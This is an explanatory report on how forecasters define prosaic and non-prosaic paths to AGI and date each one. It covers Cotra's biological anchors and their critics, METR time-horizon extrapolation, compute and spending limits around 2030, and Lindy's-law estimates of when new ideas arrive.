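# Prosaic and non-prosaic paths to advanced AI, and how they bear on timeline estimates

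## What counts as a prosaic or a non-prosaic path

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. Forecasts of when it will arrive are usually timelines, meaning probability distributions over dates. Most timelines rest on a view of the path, the kind of technical progress that leads to AGI. On a prosaic path, developers reach AGI by scaling and refining methods they already have. On a non-prosaic path, scaling cannot produce AGI until somebody finds at least one fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works.

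The methods in question today are mostly those behind large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, built on a design called the transformer, with many layers of simple computing units. The **strengths** of the connections between units are adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text across a huge amount of human writing, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A growing share of this second stage uses tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as code and mathematical proofs, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions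 it isn't enough* (2026), a survey of attempts to move past LLMs by the news outlet Transformer. Developers then freeze the weights, so conversations with users don't change the model.

Scaling means improving such a system by adding computing power, data or parameters while keeping broadly the same method. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion.

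### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, introduced this sense of the word "prosaic" in November 2016. He meant an AGI whose construction would not reveal "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" or turn up "unknown unknowns". AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* still uses this wording. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes prosaic AI more briefly as AI that looks like current AI systems.

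He was contrasting this with an AGI built on some qualitative insight into how thinking works, which nobody had in 2016 or could describe in advance. With prosaic AGI, he thought, people could already write code that might produce it, given enough computing power and tuning. He sketched a system in which a large neural network reproduces the fast, intuitive part of human thought and is coupled to simple mechanisms such as attention and short- and long-term memory. He expected reinforcement learning to be used to train it.

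In 2016, Christiano saw a reasonable chance, above 10%, that people would build prosaic AGI, and he thought it more likely the sooner AGI came. The 10% is a lower bound, so it doesn't show that he thought the prosaic path was the probable one. He knew of no convincing argument against the possibility, and he thought thirty years of experience had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding "how to think". He guessed that somebody in 1990 could easily have given the same cluster of possibilities a 10–20% chance.

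Christiano defined prosaic AGI in 2016, a year before Google researchers published the transformer. He listed model architectures and optimization strategies among the details that builders of prosaic AGI would still have to learn. By that standard the transformer was a detail, and there is a good case that everything LLM developers have added since is too.

"Prosaic AGI" is the claim that AGI will be built with known techniques. "Prosaic alignment" is safety research that assumes this claim and aims to make AI systems do what people intend. AISafety.info's examples include debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and preference learning, in which a system infers what people want from their choices. Researchers can try such proposals on existing models because the techniques already exist.

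People confuse claims about aligning prosaic AGI with claims about whether it will be built, which can mislead anyone looking for forecasts. Christiano thought prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, though he would only say that the probability of building it was above 10%. He reasoned partly that whatever AGI people do build will likely use many of the same techniques, so the work would carry over even if at least one qualitative change came first. Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation in Berkeley, thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, but they could still have expected someone to build one.

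A researcher's choice of project is weak evidence of their view about the path. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes estimated that probably more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance treat LLMs as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The figure is his own guess, and he is a critic of the group. He also observed, plausibly, that many of these people readily agree that AI methods might change in important ways before then if asked directly, but answer any other question about the future of AI as if no change were coming. They may share a working assumption more than an estimate of probability.

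### A matter of degree

There is no sharp line between ideas that are "fundamentally new" and ideas that aren't. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrated this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) by listing the landmark discoveries that led to current LLMs. They are listed here with a plain description added to each.

| Date | Landmark | Plain description |
|---|---|---|
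| 1950s | Neural networks | Simple units whose connections change with experience |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Such units stacked in layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Many-layered networks that learn from large datasets on fast chips |
| 2017 | Transformer, LLM | The network design behind today's language models |
| 2022 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, chatbots | People rate answers, and training favours the kind they prefer |
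| 2024 | Chain of thought, test-time compute | The model works through intermediate steps, spending more computation before it answers |

Alexander treats the list as an evolutionary tree. All current chatbots share a recent common ancestor, but they share only a very distant one with everything else that descends from the multi-layer perceptron. He asks how recent an ancestor AGI and LLMs will share. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the first AGIs may well come from deep learning but not from LLMs, which puts the fork between 2010 and 2017. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Alexander also estimates how soon a new paradigm might appear, but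 the tree is useful without that estimate because it lets us ask how far back AGI's branch starts, not just whether AGI needs a new paradigm. Two people who agree that it does can mean forks decades apart.

A tree leaves out grafting, the joining of separate branches, which happens often in technology. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto were working out the mathematics of reinforcement learning in the 1980s, on a branch that Alexander's list omits, and LLM developers joined it to their own decades later. Marcus forecasts another graft, as does Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argued in a long reply to Byrnes that developers could combine an early, weak version of any new paradigm with LLMs. In such a case, the common ancestor is recent or remote depending on which parent one follows.

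The term "LLM" also varies in scope. Byrnes uses it for a broad class of systems that often includes image and sound processing, further training after pretraining, tool use, and scaffolding (ordinary software that organises a model's work). A sceptic speaking at the World Science Festival used it much more narrowly. He said most recent progress came from the "harness" around the model, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, which he counted as symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules. In his view, the field is already moving away from scaling. Byrnes would call the same product an LLM. The two could agree on every fact about how a coding agent works and still disagree about whether its success supports the prosaic path.

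### Three tests

A forecaster who wants to assign a probability to a prosaic path therefore has to choose a test for what counts as prosaic. At least three tests are in use, though people rarely say which one they are applying.

Under an architecture test, AGI is prosaic if its core is the same kind of network as in today's leading models, a transformer. The attraction is that anyone can check. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question of this type, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), which asks about the position on 1 January 2027. The question's 19 forecasters put the chance at 98%. The drawback is that an architecture can change for dull reasons. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. Suppose he finds a cheaper network that learns from the same data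 in the same way. AGI built on it would fail the architecture test, although nobody would have learned anything new about intelligence. (Architecture still matters for dates. Byrnes points out that transformers and an older design, the LSTM, follow different curves of performance against computing power, so a forecast that extrapolates one curve can break when the design changes.)

A learning test classifies a system by how it acquires its abilities. LLMs acquire theirs mainly by absorbing human-made data through gradient descent, with reinforcement learning on top, and they stop learning before release. AGI is prosaic under this test if it learns the same way. People who doubt LLMs may object to their architecture or to how they learn. *Transformer* describes one camp that believes the structure of these models will never let them represent the world as humans do, and another that suspects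 the problem is their training.

Some writers group new architectures with new learning algorithms. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) defines current LLMs to exclude systems with a radically new architecture, such as a transformer trained jointly with a large knowledge graph, and systems that use a significantly different learning algorithm in place of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. It concedes that borderline cases could stretch this category until it became meaningless, but defends the category on the ground that no such cases existed in 2023.

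Under Christiano's new-idea test, AGI is prosaic if building it takes no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, however much engineering it takes. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* (October 2025) uses a similar test when it defines "in-paradigm research" as research that requires no "genuine innovation". The new-idea test comes closest to what people usually want to know, but it is the hardest to apply because observers often judge in hindsight whether an idea was fundamental. It also needs a fixed baseline date. Without one, all progress becomes prosaic in retrospect, because every technique stops being new once people know it.

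Three possible routes for AI development show how far the tests diverge.

| Development | Architecture test | Learning test | New-idea test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | Prosaic | Prosaic while pretraining supplies most of the knowledge | Prosaic |
| An LLM with lasting memory and continual learning | Prosaic if the core stays a transformer | Non-prosaic if the weights keep changing in use | Depends on whether known techniques suffice |
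| A brain-like learner trained from scratch | Non-prosaic, unless it runs on a transformer | Non-prosaic | Non-prosaic if it needs an undiscovered principle |

Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning is currently easy to classify as prosaic. The network is a transformer, and the idea of learning by trial and error was decades old when LLM developers adopted it. That classification could change under the learning test, though. According to Transformer, most of what these models know still comes from pretraining, and reinforcement learning refines how they reason over it. If trial and error came to supply most of their knowledge, the same family of products would gradually leave the prosaic category.

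Lasting memory and continual learning are harder to classify. Current models keep what a user tells them in the context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. *Real AGI* lists the ways people keep learning alongside their equivalents in systems built around a language model, and it matches the context window to human working memory. A developer can partly provide lasting memory and continual learning by letting a model store notes and look them up later. This approach leaves the weights frozen and is prosaic by all three tests. Christiano's 2016 sketch already included long-term memory attached to a large network.

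Continual learning in the fuller sense means that the weights themselves change with experience after release, as a person's brain does. That fails the learning test. Whether it also fails the new-idea test depends on whether engineers can make it work reliably with existing techniques, which nobody knows yet. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* with a background in modelling the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, holds a view on the border between prosaic and non-prosaic. The commenter thinks current LLMs lack some essential ingredient, but that AGI will probably look like "extra stuff stapled to an LLM" and not like a whole new paradigm.

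Byrnes himself expects the brain-like learner. He regards the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from a random state, and he takes it as proof that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which LLMs lack and researchers have yet to find. There are dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and they all conflict. His *My AGI Threat Model* describes a system with a world-model for understanding its surroundings, a value function that rates situations and even abstract thoughts, and a planner that chooses what to do, all of which keep updating in use. Imitation of human text is not central. He points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having grown up with a grammatical language to copy, and says that an LLM that had never seen grammatical language would not start producing it. As Byrnes describes it, this path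 is non-prosaic by all three tests.

But training from scratch need not involve an undiscovered principle. David Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where his 2017 system AlphaZero beat the leading chess program without training on examples of chess games. This April he raised over $1 billion for a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims to build superintelligence through experience and play, without imitating human data. This is a sharp break with LLMs, and it fails the learning test outright. Yet if a scaled-up relative of AlphaZero reached superintelligence, it would pass the new-idea test, and it would resemble what Christiano described in 2016 more closely than ChatGPT does. Success might still take a new idea, because games have clear winners, while in much of life it isn't obvious which action deserved the reward. But arguments about timelines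 regularly conflate "not an LLM" with "non-prosaic".

### Why two probabilities may not conflict

The commenter who expects extra parts to be added to an LLM could give the prosaic path a high probability under the architecture test and a low one under the new-idea test without changing their prediction. Published numbers have the same problem. Metaculus forecasters put 98% on transformers staying in front on a language benchmark, while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a recent interview that there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. These figures are compatible, partly because the benchmark is a long way short of AGI. But even if both forecasts had the same target and date, a transformer could remain the core of a system that needed a big idea somewhere else. Similarly, two forecasters who both give the prosaic path 70% may expect very different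 things to happen.

From here on, "prosaic" has the new-idea sense, with the methods known in October 2026 as the baseline. A more efficient network from Shazeer would leave the path prosaic, as would continual learning if engineers assemble it from known parts. Byrnes's undiscovered core of intelligence would make the path non-prosaic, even if developers then added it to an LLM. This report uses the new-idea sense because timelines depend heavily on whether advanced AI requires a discovery of unknown difficulty, and swapping components is not such a discovery. The definition is vague, but a forecaster can make it less so by naming the missing idea, or at least the ability that seems to require one.

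This choice has a slightly odd result if LLMs fall short of AGI but become good enough researchers to find the missing idea themselves. The path would count as non-prosaic, because AGI would still have needed the idea, but the date would depend largely on how quickly prosaic methods improved. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Convergent Research, raised this possibility when speaking to Transformer, using continual learning as his example, though he doubts it will happen soon. Byrnes expects LLMs to help only in the way other research tools have.

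## How forecasters date a prosaic path

If AGI needs no new idea, its date depends largely on quantities that people already track, such as how much companies spend on chips. Forecasters who expect a prosaic path tend to choose a measure of progress, decide what value of it would amount to AGI, extrapolate whatever drives it, and find the year in which the projection reaches that value. Critics mostly dispute the target value, because nobody has built an AGI and measured it, whereas the trends usually have years of data behind them. However, the worst mistake in the best-known forecast of this kind was in a trend.

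### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report that used computing power to measure progress toward transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. That isn't quite AGI, although many people who discuss the report use the terms interchangeably. Cotra asked when a developer would be able to afford the computation needed to train a single transformative model. She shared the report as a draft, and her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described the particular estimates as "very much in flux".

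Computation here means the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra estimated how many a transformative model would take with 2020 algorithms by using the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. The computation that "trained" the brain could include only one childhood or all of evolution, so she turned the possible answers into six "biological anchors" and gave each a weight. The figures below come from a 2022 walkthrough of Cotra's model by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI.

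| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Typical FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs between birth and age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, learning from examples seconds or minutes long | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-like network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with examples up to about 12 days long | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
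| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with examples up to about 32 years long | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept back the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. She started with the number of operations a brain performs per second and assumed a network that performs about as many for each second of experience. She estimated its number of parameters from the typical ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks. To estimate how many training examples it would need, she used scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's size, its data and its performance. Then she multiplied by the "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the system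 better or worse. This is very short for a model learning to predict words, but could be months for one learning to run a company. Cotra named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty.

The rest of the model covers what developers can afford. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed to get the same result every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years from 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

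Multiplied together, these trends make effective compute (computing power adjusted for gains in the efficiency of algorithms) grow about 2.5 times a year. The medium-horizon anchor is eleven and a half factors of ten above GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP. Closing that gap at this rate takes about 29 years, which gives a date of 2049. This is only a rough check, because Cotra expected a surge in spending before 2025 and capped all three trends. But the result is very close to the full model's median date for transformative AI, 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The full model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

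### The trend that Cotra misjudged

Scott Alexander estimated in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Cotra's forecast was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), he found that most of its parts had held up well. Progress had come from building giant data centres, as Cotra expected, and she had been close on both spending and the price of computation. But her dates were about twenty years later than most current forecasts.

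Alexander traces the gap mainly to algorithms. Cotra had assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 showed a gain of about 200% a year. John Crox had used the same data in 2025 to check Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson's model allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch's numbers, Crox got 2030. Epoch's figures have a similar effect on the rough calculation above. They imply that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, so the eleven and a half factors of ten take about 11 years and the date becomes 2031.

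Cotra had relied mostly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a benchmark they can aim at than on a transformative ability that nobody can yet measure. Later research suggested a faster rate instead, because efficiency improves slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and much faster at the frontier.

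Some readers suspect that Cotra, as a foundation's researcher, was always going to arrive at a respectable date and would have adjusted another number if this one had come out differently. That is hard to rule out. She shortened her median to 2040 in 2022, mostly after further thought and conversation, which shows that the framework had room for earlier dates. But her adjustment to the 16-month figure explains only part of the error, since the rough calculation gives 2043 without it. The larger problem was that the only study she considered usable measured the wrong kind of task, and she acknowledged that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

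Two critics had noticed this weakness earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two casually chosen numbers, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra should have entered the rates as ranges, not single values. Ranges would have widened her final distribution, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

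Alexander is somewhat reassured that correcting one number brings the model into line with current opinion, because it suggests that the method worked and an input was wrong. This is fair for the trends. But nobody has tested the target, because AGI hasn't arrived, and current opinion isn't an independent check, since Cotra's framework helped to form it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole method was unsound. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue with a series of forecasters, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, projected that supercomputers would match it around 2010, and expected strong AI then too. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but there was still no strong AI.

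Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. He thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. The brain's power use, about 20 watts, is also a biological quantity, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers could supply a computer with that much power.

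Cotra included a rate of algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky didn't think a smooth rate could represent new knowledge. If algorithms had simply become twice as efficient every two or three years since 2006, somebody with only 2006 techniques could have matched any 2021 AI system by using about fifty times as much computing power as it did. He found that absurd, since researchers in 2006 were only starting to work out how to train networks with many layers.

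He also tied the date to the path. If AGI came in 2040, he wrote, its makers would get there in some way that nobody in 2021 knew how to follow. If it came in 2025 they might use known methods, but then Cotra's forecast would be wrong anyway. AI researchers look for cheaper ways to reach the next milestone, and three decades gives them a long time to look. (He was also rude about the 2050 median, citing "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.)

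Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (December 2021) that the report was most useful for setting a loose upper bound on timelines, as he had in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He reasoned that once a developer can afford to train a transformative model by brute force, somebody will either do that or have found something cheaper. A new paradigm would therefore bring AGI sooner than the model implied, as Cotra had also written. She expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, when data shortages or testing might hold developers back, and to understate the chance of it arriving by 2075, because researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path" by then.

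Karnofsky was less impressed by Platt's law, which he thought past forecasts fit only loosely. Judged against Karnofsky's own median of about 2060, Moravec had done rather well for someone predicting an unprecedented technology decades ahead. Karnofsky also thought it overconfident to expect a new paradigm to dominate by 2040, because deep learning had produced most of the field's breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

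The upper-bound defence is good, but it depends on the brute-force method eventually working, which Yudkowsky doubted. He guessed that scaling up the exact GPT design would level off at about what GPT-4 would do, "but not much better". The defence is also somewhat more modest than the report's own claim. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra says her probabilities are most reasonably read as a rough central estimate, neither conservative nor aggressive.

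So far, AI progress has fitted Yudkowsky's early dates better than Cotra's, but it has followed the prosaic path she expected. Alexander points out that Yudkowsky argued for early dates on the grounds that either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find a new paradigm in the meantime. The first seems to be what happened. The nearest thing to a break in the trend came in 2024, when developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and progress sped up. Some of Alexander's critics say this is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, since it opened up a way of turning computation into ability that Cotra hadn't modelled. It did change what developers use computation for, but it still counts as prosaic by the new-idea test, and Yudkowsky had been talking about methods that nobody knew.

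### Extrapolating task horizons

Newer forecasts often extrapolate from what AI systems can do rather than from comparisons with the brain. The usual measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs models on the same tasks and measures how each model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half its attempts. By METR's estimates, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of about 3.5 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026.

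From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, though several recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. To turn this into a date, a forecaster picks a target horizon and counts the doublings needed to reach it. For example, a working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as a 16-hour horizon, so going from one to the other takes almost exactly seven doublings.

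| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 hours (three working weeks) | 2.9 | 12 months | 20 months |
| 500 hours (about three working months) | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

Counting from spring 2026, models would reach a working year between the summer of 2028 and the spring of 2030.

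A working year may not be the right target. Alexander argues for a shorter one, since most projects take less than a year or divide into parts that do. He also asks whether the average employee stays at an AI company for more than a year. If not, people who each contribute less than a year can evidently do valuable work in succession. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed that AI could begin seriously improving itself with a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. That range roughly matches the first two rows of the table.

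The group's current model uses the horizon trend to estimate when AI could take over the programming at an AI company. It then estimates when AI could also choose which experiments to run, and feeds the resulting speed-up back into the rate of progress. In April 2026 the group put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Given the group's range of targets, that pace would bring AI to the start of serious self-improvement between about spring 2027 and early 2028. These dates simply extrapolate the trend and are not the group's median. Alexander notes that the horizon the group has in mind might correspond to a very different number on METR's chart. AI that can improve itself would also need to advance further before it could do essentially all human cognitive work.

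The starting point is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far above 16 hours the best models are. But an error here would move the dates less than an error in the doubling time could. If the true figure were 32 hours, every date in the table would move earlier by one doubling, or four to seven months. Assuming a doubling time of four months when it is really seven would shift a date seven doublings away by nearly two years.

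A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR needs tasks that a stranger can start from written instructions and that somebody can score. Real jobs involve half-stated goals, colleagues, and results that take months to judge. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the tests, and once somebody finds a way to measure a skill, developers soon train for it. Skills that nobody has measured well probably improve more slowly, so a forecaster who applies the measured pace to a whole job will tend to predict too early a date. In 2025 programmers could say that models outscored them on coding tests but still couldn't do their jobs unaided for an hour. Models have improved a great deal since, but the bias toward measurable skills doesn't depend on any particular model.

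Some forecasters correct for this by adding time for each gap they can identify, such as slow feedback, very large codebases and cost. This helps, but they have to guess how long each gap will take to close, and they can't account for gaps they haven't noticed.

### Why growth may slow around 2030

All these extrapolations assume that the inputs keep growing. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that they can keep growing at the same rate until about 2028, and perhaps 2032, but not for much longer. He estimated that training compute was growing more than fourfold a year and that better algorithms were making it about three times as effective each year, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow roughly 250,000-fold in five years. The increase was similar between GPT-2, which could barely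 stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4.

Money is the most obvious limit. Epoch AI now puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and thinks that producing computing power faster would take "dramatic economic changes". Tom's Hardware reported that the four biggest American spenders planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in 2026. If the whole $1 trillion grew at that rate, it would approach $10 trillion in 2030, about a third of what the United States currently produces in a year. AI could conceivably earn enough to justify that, but if it doesn't, investors will stop well before spending reaches that level.

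Chips and electricity take time as well as money. Chip factories take years to build. AI companies can outbid other buyers for the output of existing factories, but only until they are buying most of it. The largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts by Epoch's September 2026 estimate, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. If the largest site doubled in capacity each year, it would need the output of about 15 reactors by 2030.

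Data used to look like the tightest constraint because the supply of human writing is limited. Reinforcement learning has loosened that constraint, since developers can take a model's correct solutions to, say, mathematics problems and train the next model on them. Data is still scarce in subjects where a computer can't check the answer.

Reinforcement learning also produced a burst of progress that developers can't repeat. The reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, probably cost only about $1 million in computation. A large company could spend a thousand times as much without much strain, and make quick gains. Once this stage takes up a large share of all training computation, it can grow only as fast as the total. According to Epoch AI, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were already saying in early 2025 that they couldn't keep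 scaling it up at the same rate.

Todd concludes that AI companies will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly, in which case AGI may come much later. He allows for outcomes in between, which deserve more weight than this two-way split suggests. By Epoch's estimate, frontier AI companies use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so they could keep growing for a while by taking a larger share. AI systems might also do enough of the research to keep algorithms improving as growth in the supply of chips slows. And chips would keep getting better during a slowdown, as they did for decades before the AI boom.

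### An early peak in the hazard rate

The slowdown affects both the median and the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. On a prosaic path, the hazard rate depends on how much developers increase effective compute each year. If nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, each further tenfold increase could be enough to reach it.

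In an invented example, a forecaster is sure that the path is prosaic and thinks the compute requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next ten factors of ten. The forecaster expects effective compute to grow tenfold a year from 2027 to 2030 and to double each year after that. The chance of AGI in 2027 is then one in ten. If it doesn't arrive, nine factors of ten remain, so the hazard rate for 2028 is one in nine, or 11%. It rises to 12.5% in 2029 and 14% in 2030. In 2031 developers cover only about a third of a factor of ten, with six still to go, so the hazard rate drops to 5%. It stays near 5 or 6% for several years.

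This forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The median is 2034, only about two years later than if tenfold growth had continued, but the date by which AGI is 90% likely moves from the end of 2035 to about 2047. A forecaster with no doubts about the path can therefore think the next few years are unusually likely to produce AGI and still see a large chance that it will take decades.

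A prosaic forecast can also give a late date if it assumes that advanced AI requires enough computation. Cotra gave 30% of her weight to the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which require hundreds or millions of times more computation than the medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows at Epoch's rate of 10.7 times a year from 2020 to 2030 and then doubles each year, developers reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 2034, the long-horizon anchor in about 2042 and the evolution anchor in about 2056, all without needing a discovery. Karnofsky held a similar view in 2021. His median was about 2060, but he still thought that something not far from the GPT design was a strong contender to get there.

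## How forecasters date a non-prosaic path

If AGI needs a new idea, its date depends mostly on when somebody has that idea. Forecasters can plot spending on chips or the length of the tasks that models complete, but a plot of progress toward an undiscovered idea would stay at zero until someone had it. They therefore estimate the date indirectly. Some look at how long the field has waited for big advances before, some guess how many ideas are missing, and some reason from comparisons with the brain. Their estimates run from about 2030 to after the year 3000.

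### Waiting times

The simplest substitute is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander applied it to AI paradigms on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected another advance of that size in about nine more years. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so an advance as big as deep learning should take about sixteen more.

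The rule has a short derivation. Let *a* be the number of years since the last advance and *T* the number of years until the next one, so that the whole gap between them is *a* + *T*. Suppose that today is a random moment within the gap. Then the share of the gap that has already passed, *a*/(*a* + *T*), is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait *T* is longer than some number of years *t* only if that share is smaller than *a*/(*a* + *t*), so

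P(*T* > *t*) = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

The probability that the advance has still not come falls to three quarters after *a*/3 years, so there is a 25% chance that it comes by then. It falls to one half after *a* years, which is the median wait.

| An advance as big as | Years since (*a*) | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within | 90% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
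| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

Alexander uses the 25% column to answer people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too distant to worry about. He replies that even if they are right about the paradigm, they should give a 25% chance that it arrives within three to five years, which is about when believers in LLMs expect AGI. This works as a reply to the claim that AGI is too distant to worry about. But anyone who accepts the 25% column has to accept the other columns too, and the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance comparable to the transformer will take more than 27 years.

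Alexander's list of landmarks allows a rough test of Lindy's law. In 1976 the multi-layer perceptron was nine years old, so the law would have put the median for the next landmark at 1985. That landmark, modern deep learning, came in 2010. The law gives a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so the miss was bad luck but hardly refutes it. A second forecast in 2014, four years after deep learning, would have given a median of 2018 and been wrong by one year.

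The bigger difficulty is choosing *a*, because the median wait equals whatever value the forecaster picks. By Christiano's standard, the transformer wasn't a fundamentally new idea. One could say the same of modern deep learning, since it mostly ran descendants of the multi-layer perceptron with faster chips and more data. The count then starts in 1967, and the median wait is 59 years. Someone impressed by the reasoning models of 2024 could start the count there and get a median wait of two years.

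Another problem with Lindy's law is that it estimates when the next advance of a given size will arrive, and that advance might not provide whatever ability AI still needs to reach AGI. For example, a new design could make models a hundred times cheaper to train without making them any better at learning on the job. Alexander calls his estimate a useful upper bound on the wait, because AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon add to their number. That's plausible if the wait is for the next big advance of any kind, but not if it's for one particular idea.

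Alexander also considers the objection that researchers have already found the easy ideas. He replies that fields usually gain researchers as the remaining problems get harder, and that the two effects roughly cancel, so big advances keep coming at about the same interval. If so, Lindy's law isn't quite the right formula, because it makes the yearly chance of an advance fall from 10% at the start to about 5% after nine years without one. A steady average interval of nine years would keep that chance constant. The chance of an advance within three years would then be 28%, close to the 25% in the table, but it would reach 90% within 21 years rather than 81. His early figure therefore holds up under either assumption, while the long tail depends on Lindy's law.

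Tom Davidson tried to date AGI itself in this way before he built his successor to Cotra's model. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he used only the effort that had gone into AI research and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020, deliberately ignoring how AI systems work. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after *n* failures in a row the next attempt has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of success. If each year since 1956, when the field began, counts as one failed attempt, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 67 for 2021 and about 20% for the period to 2036.

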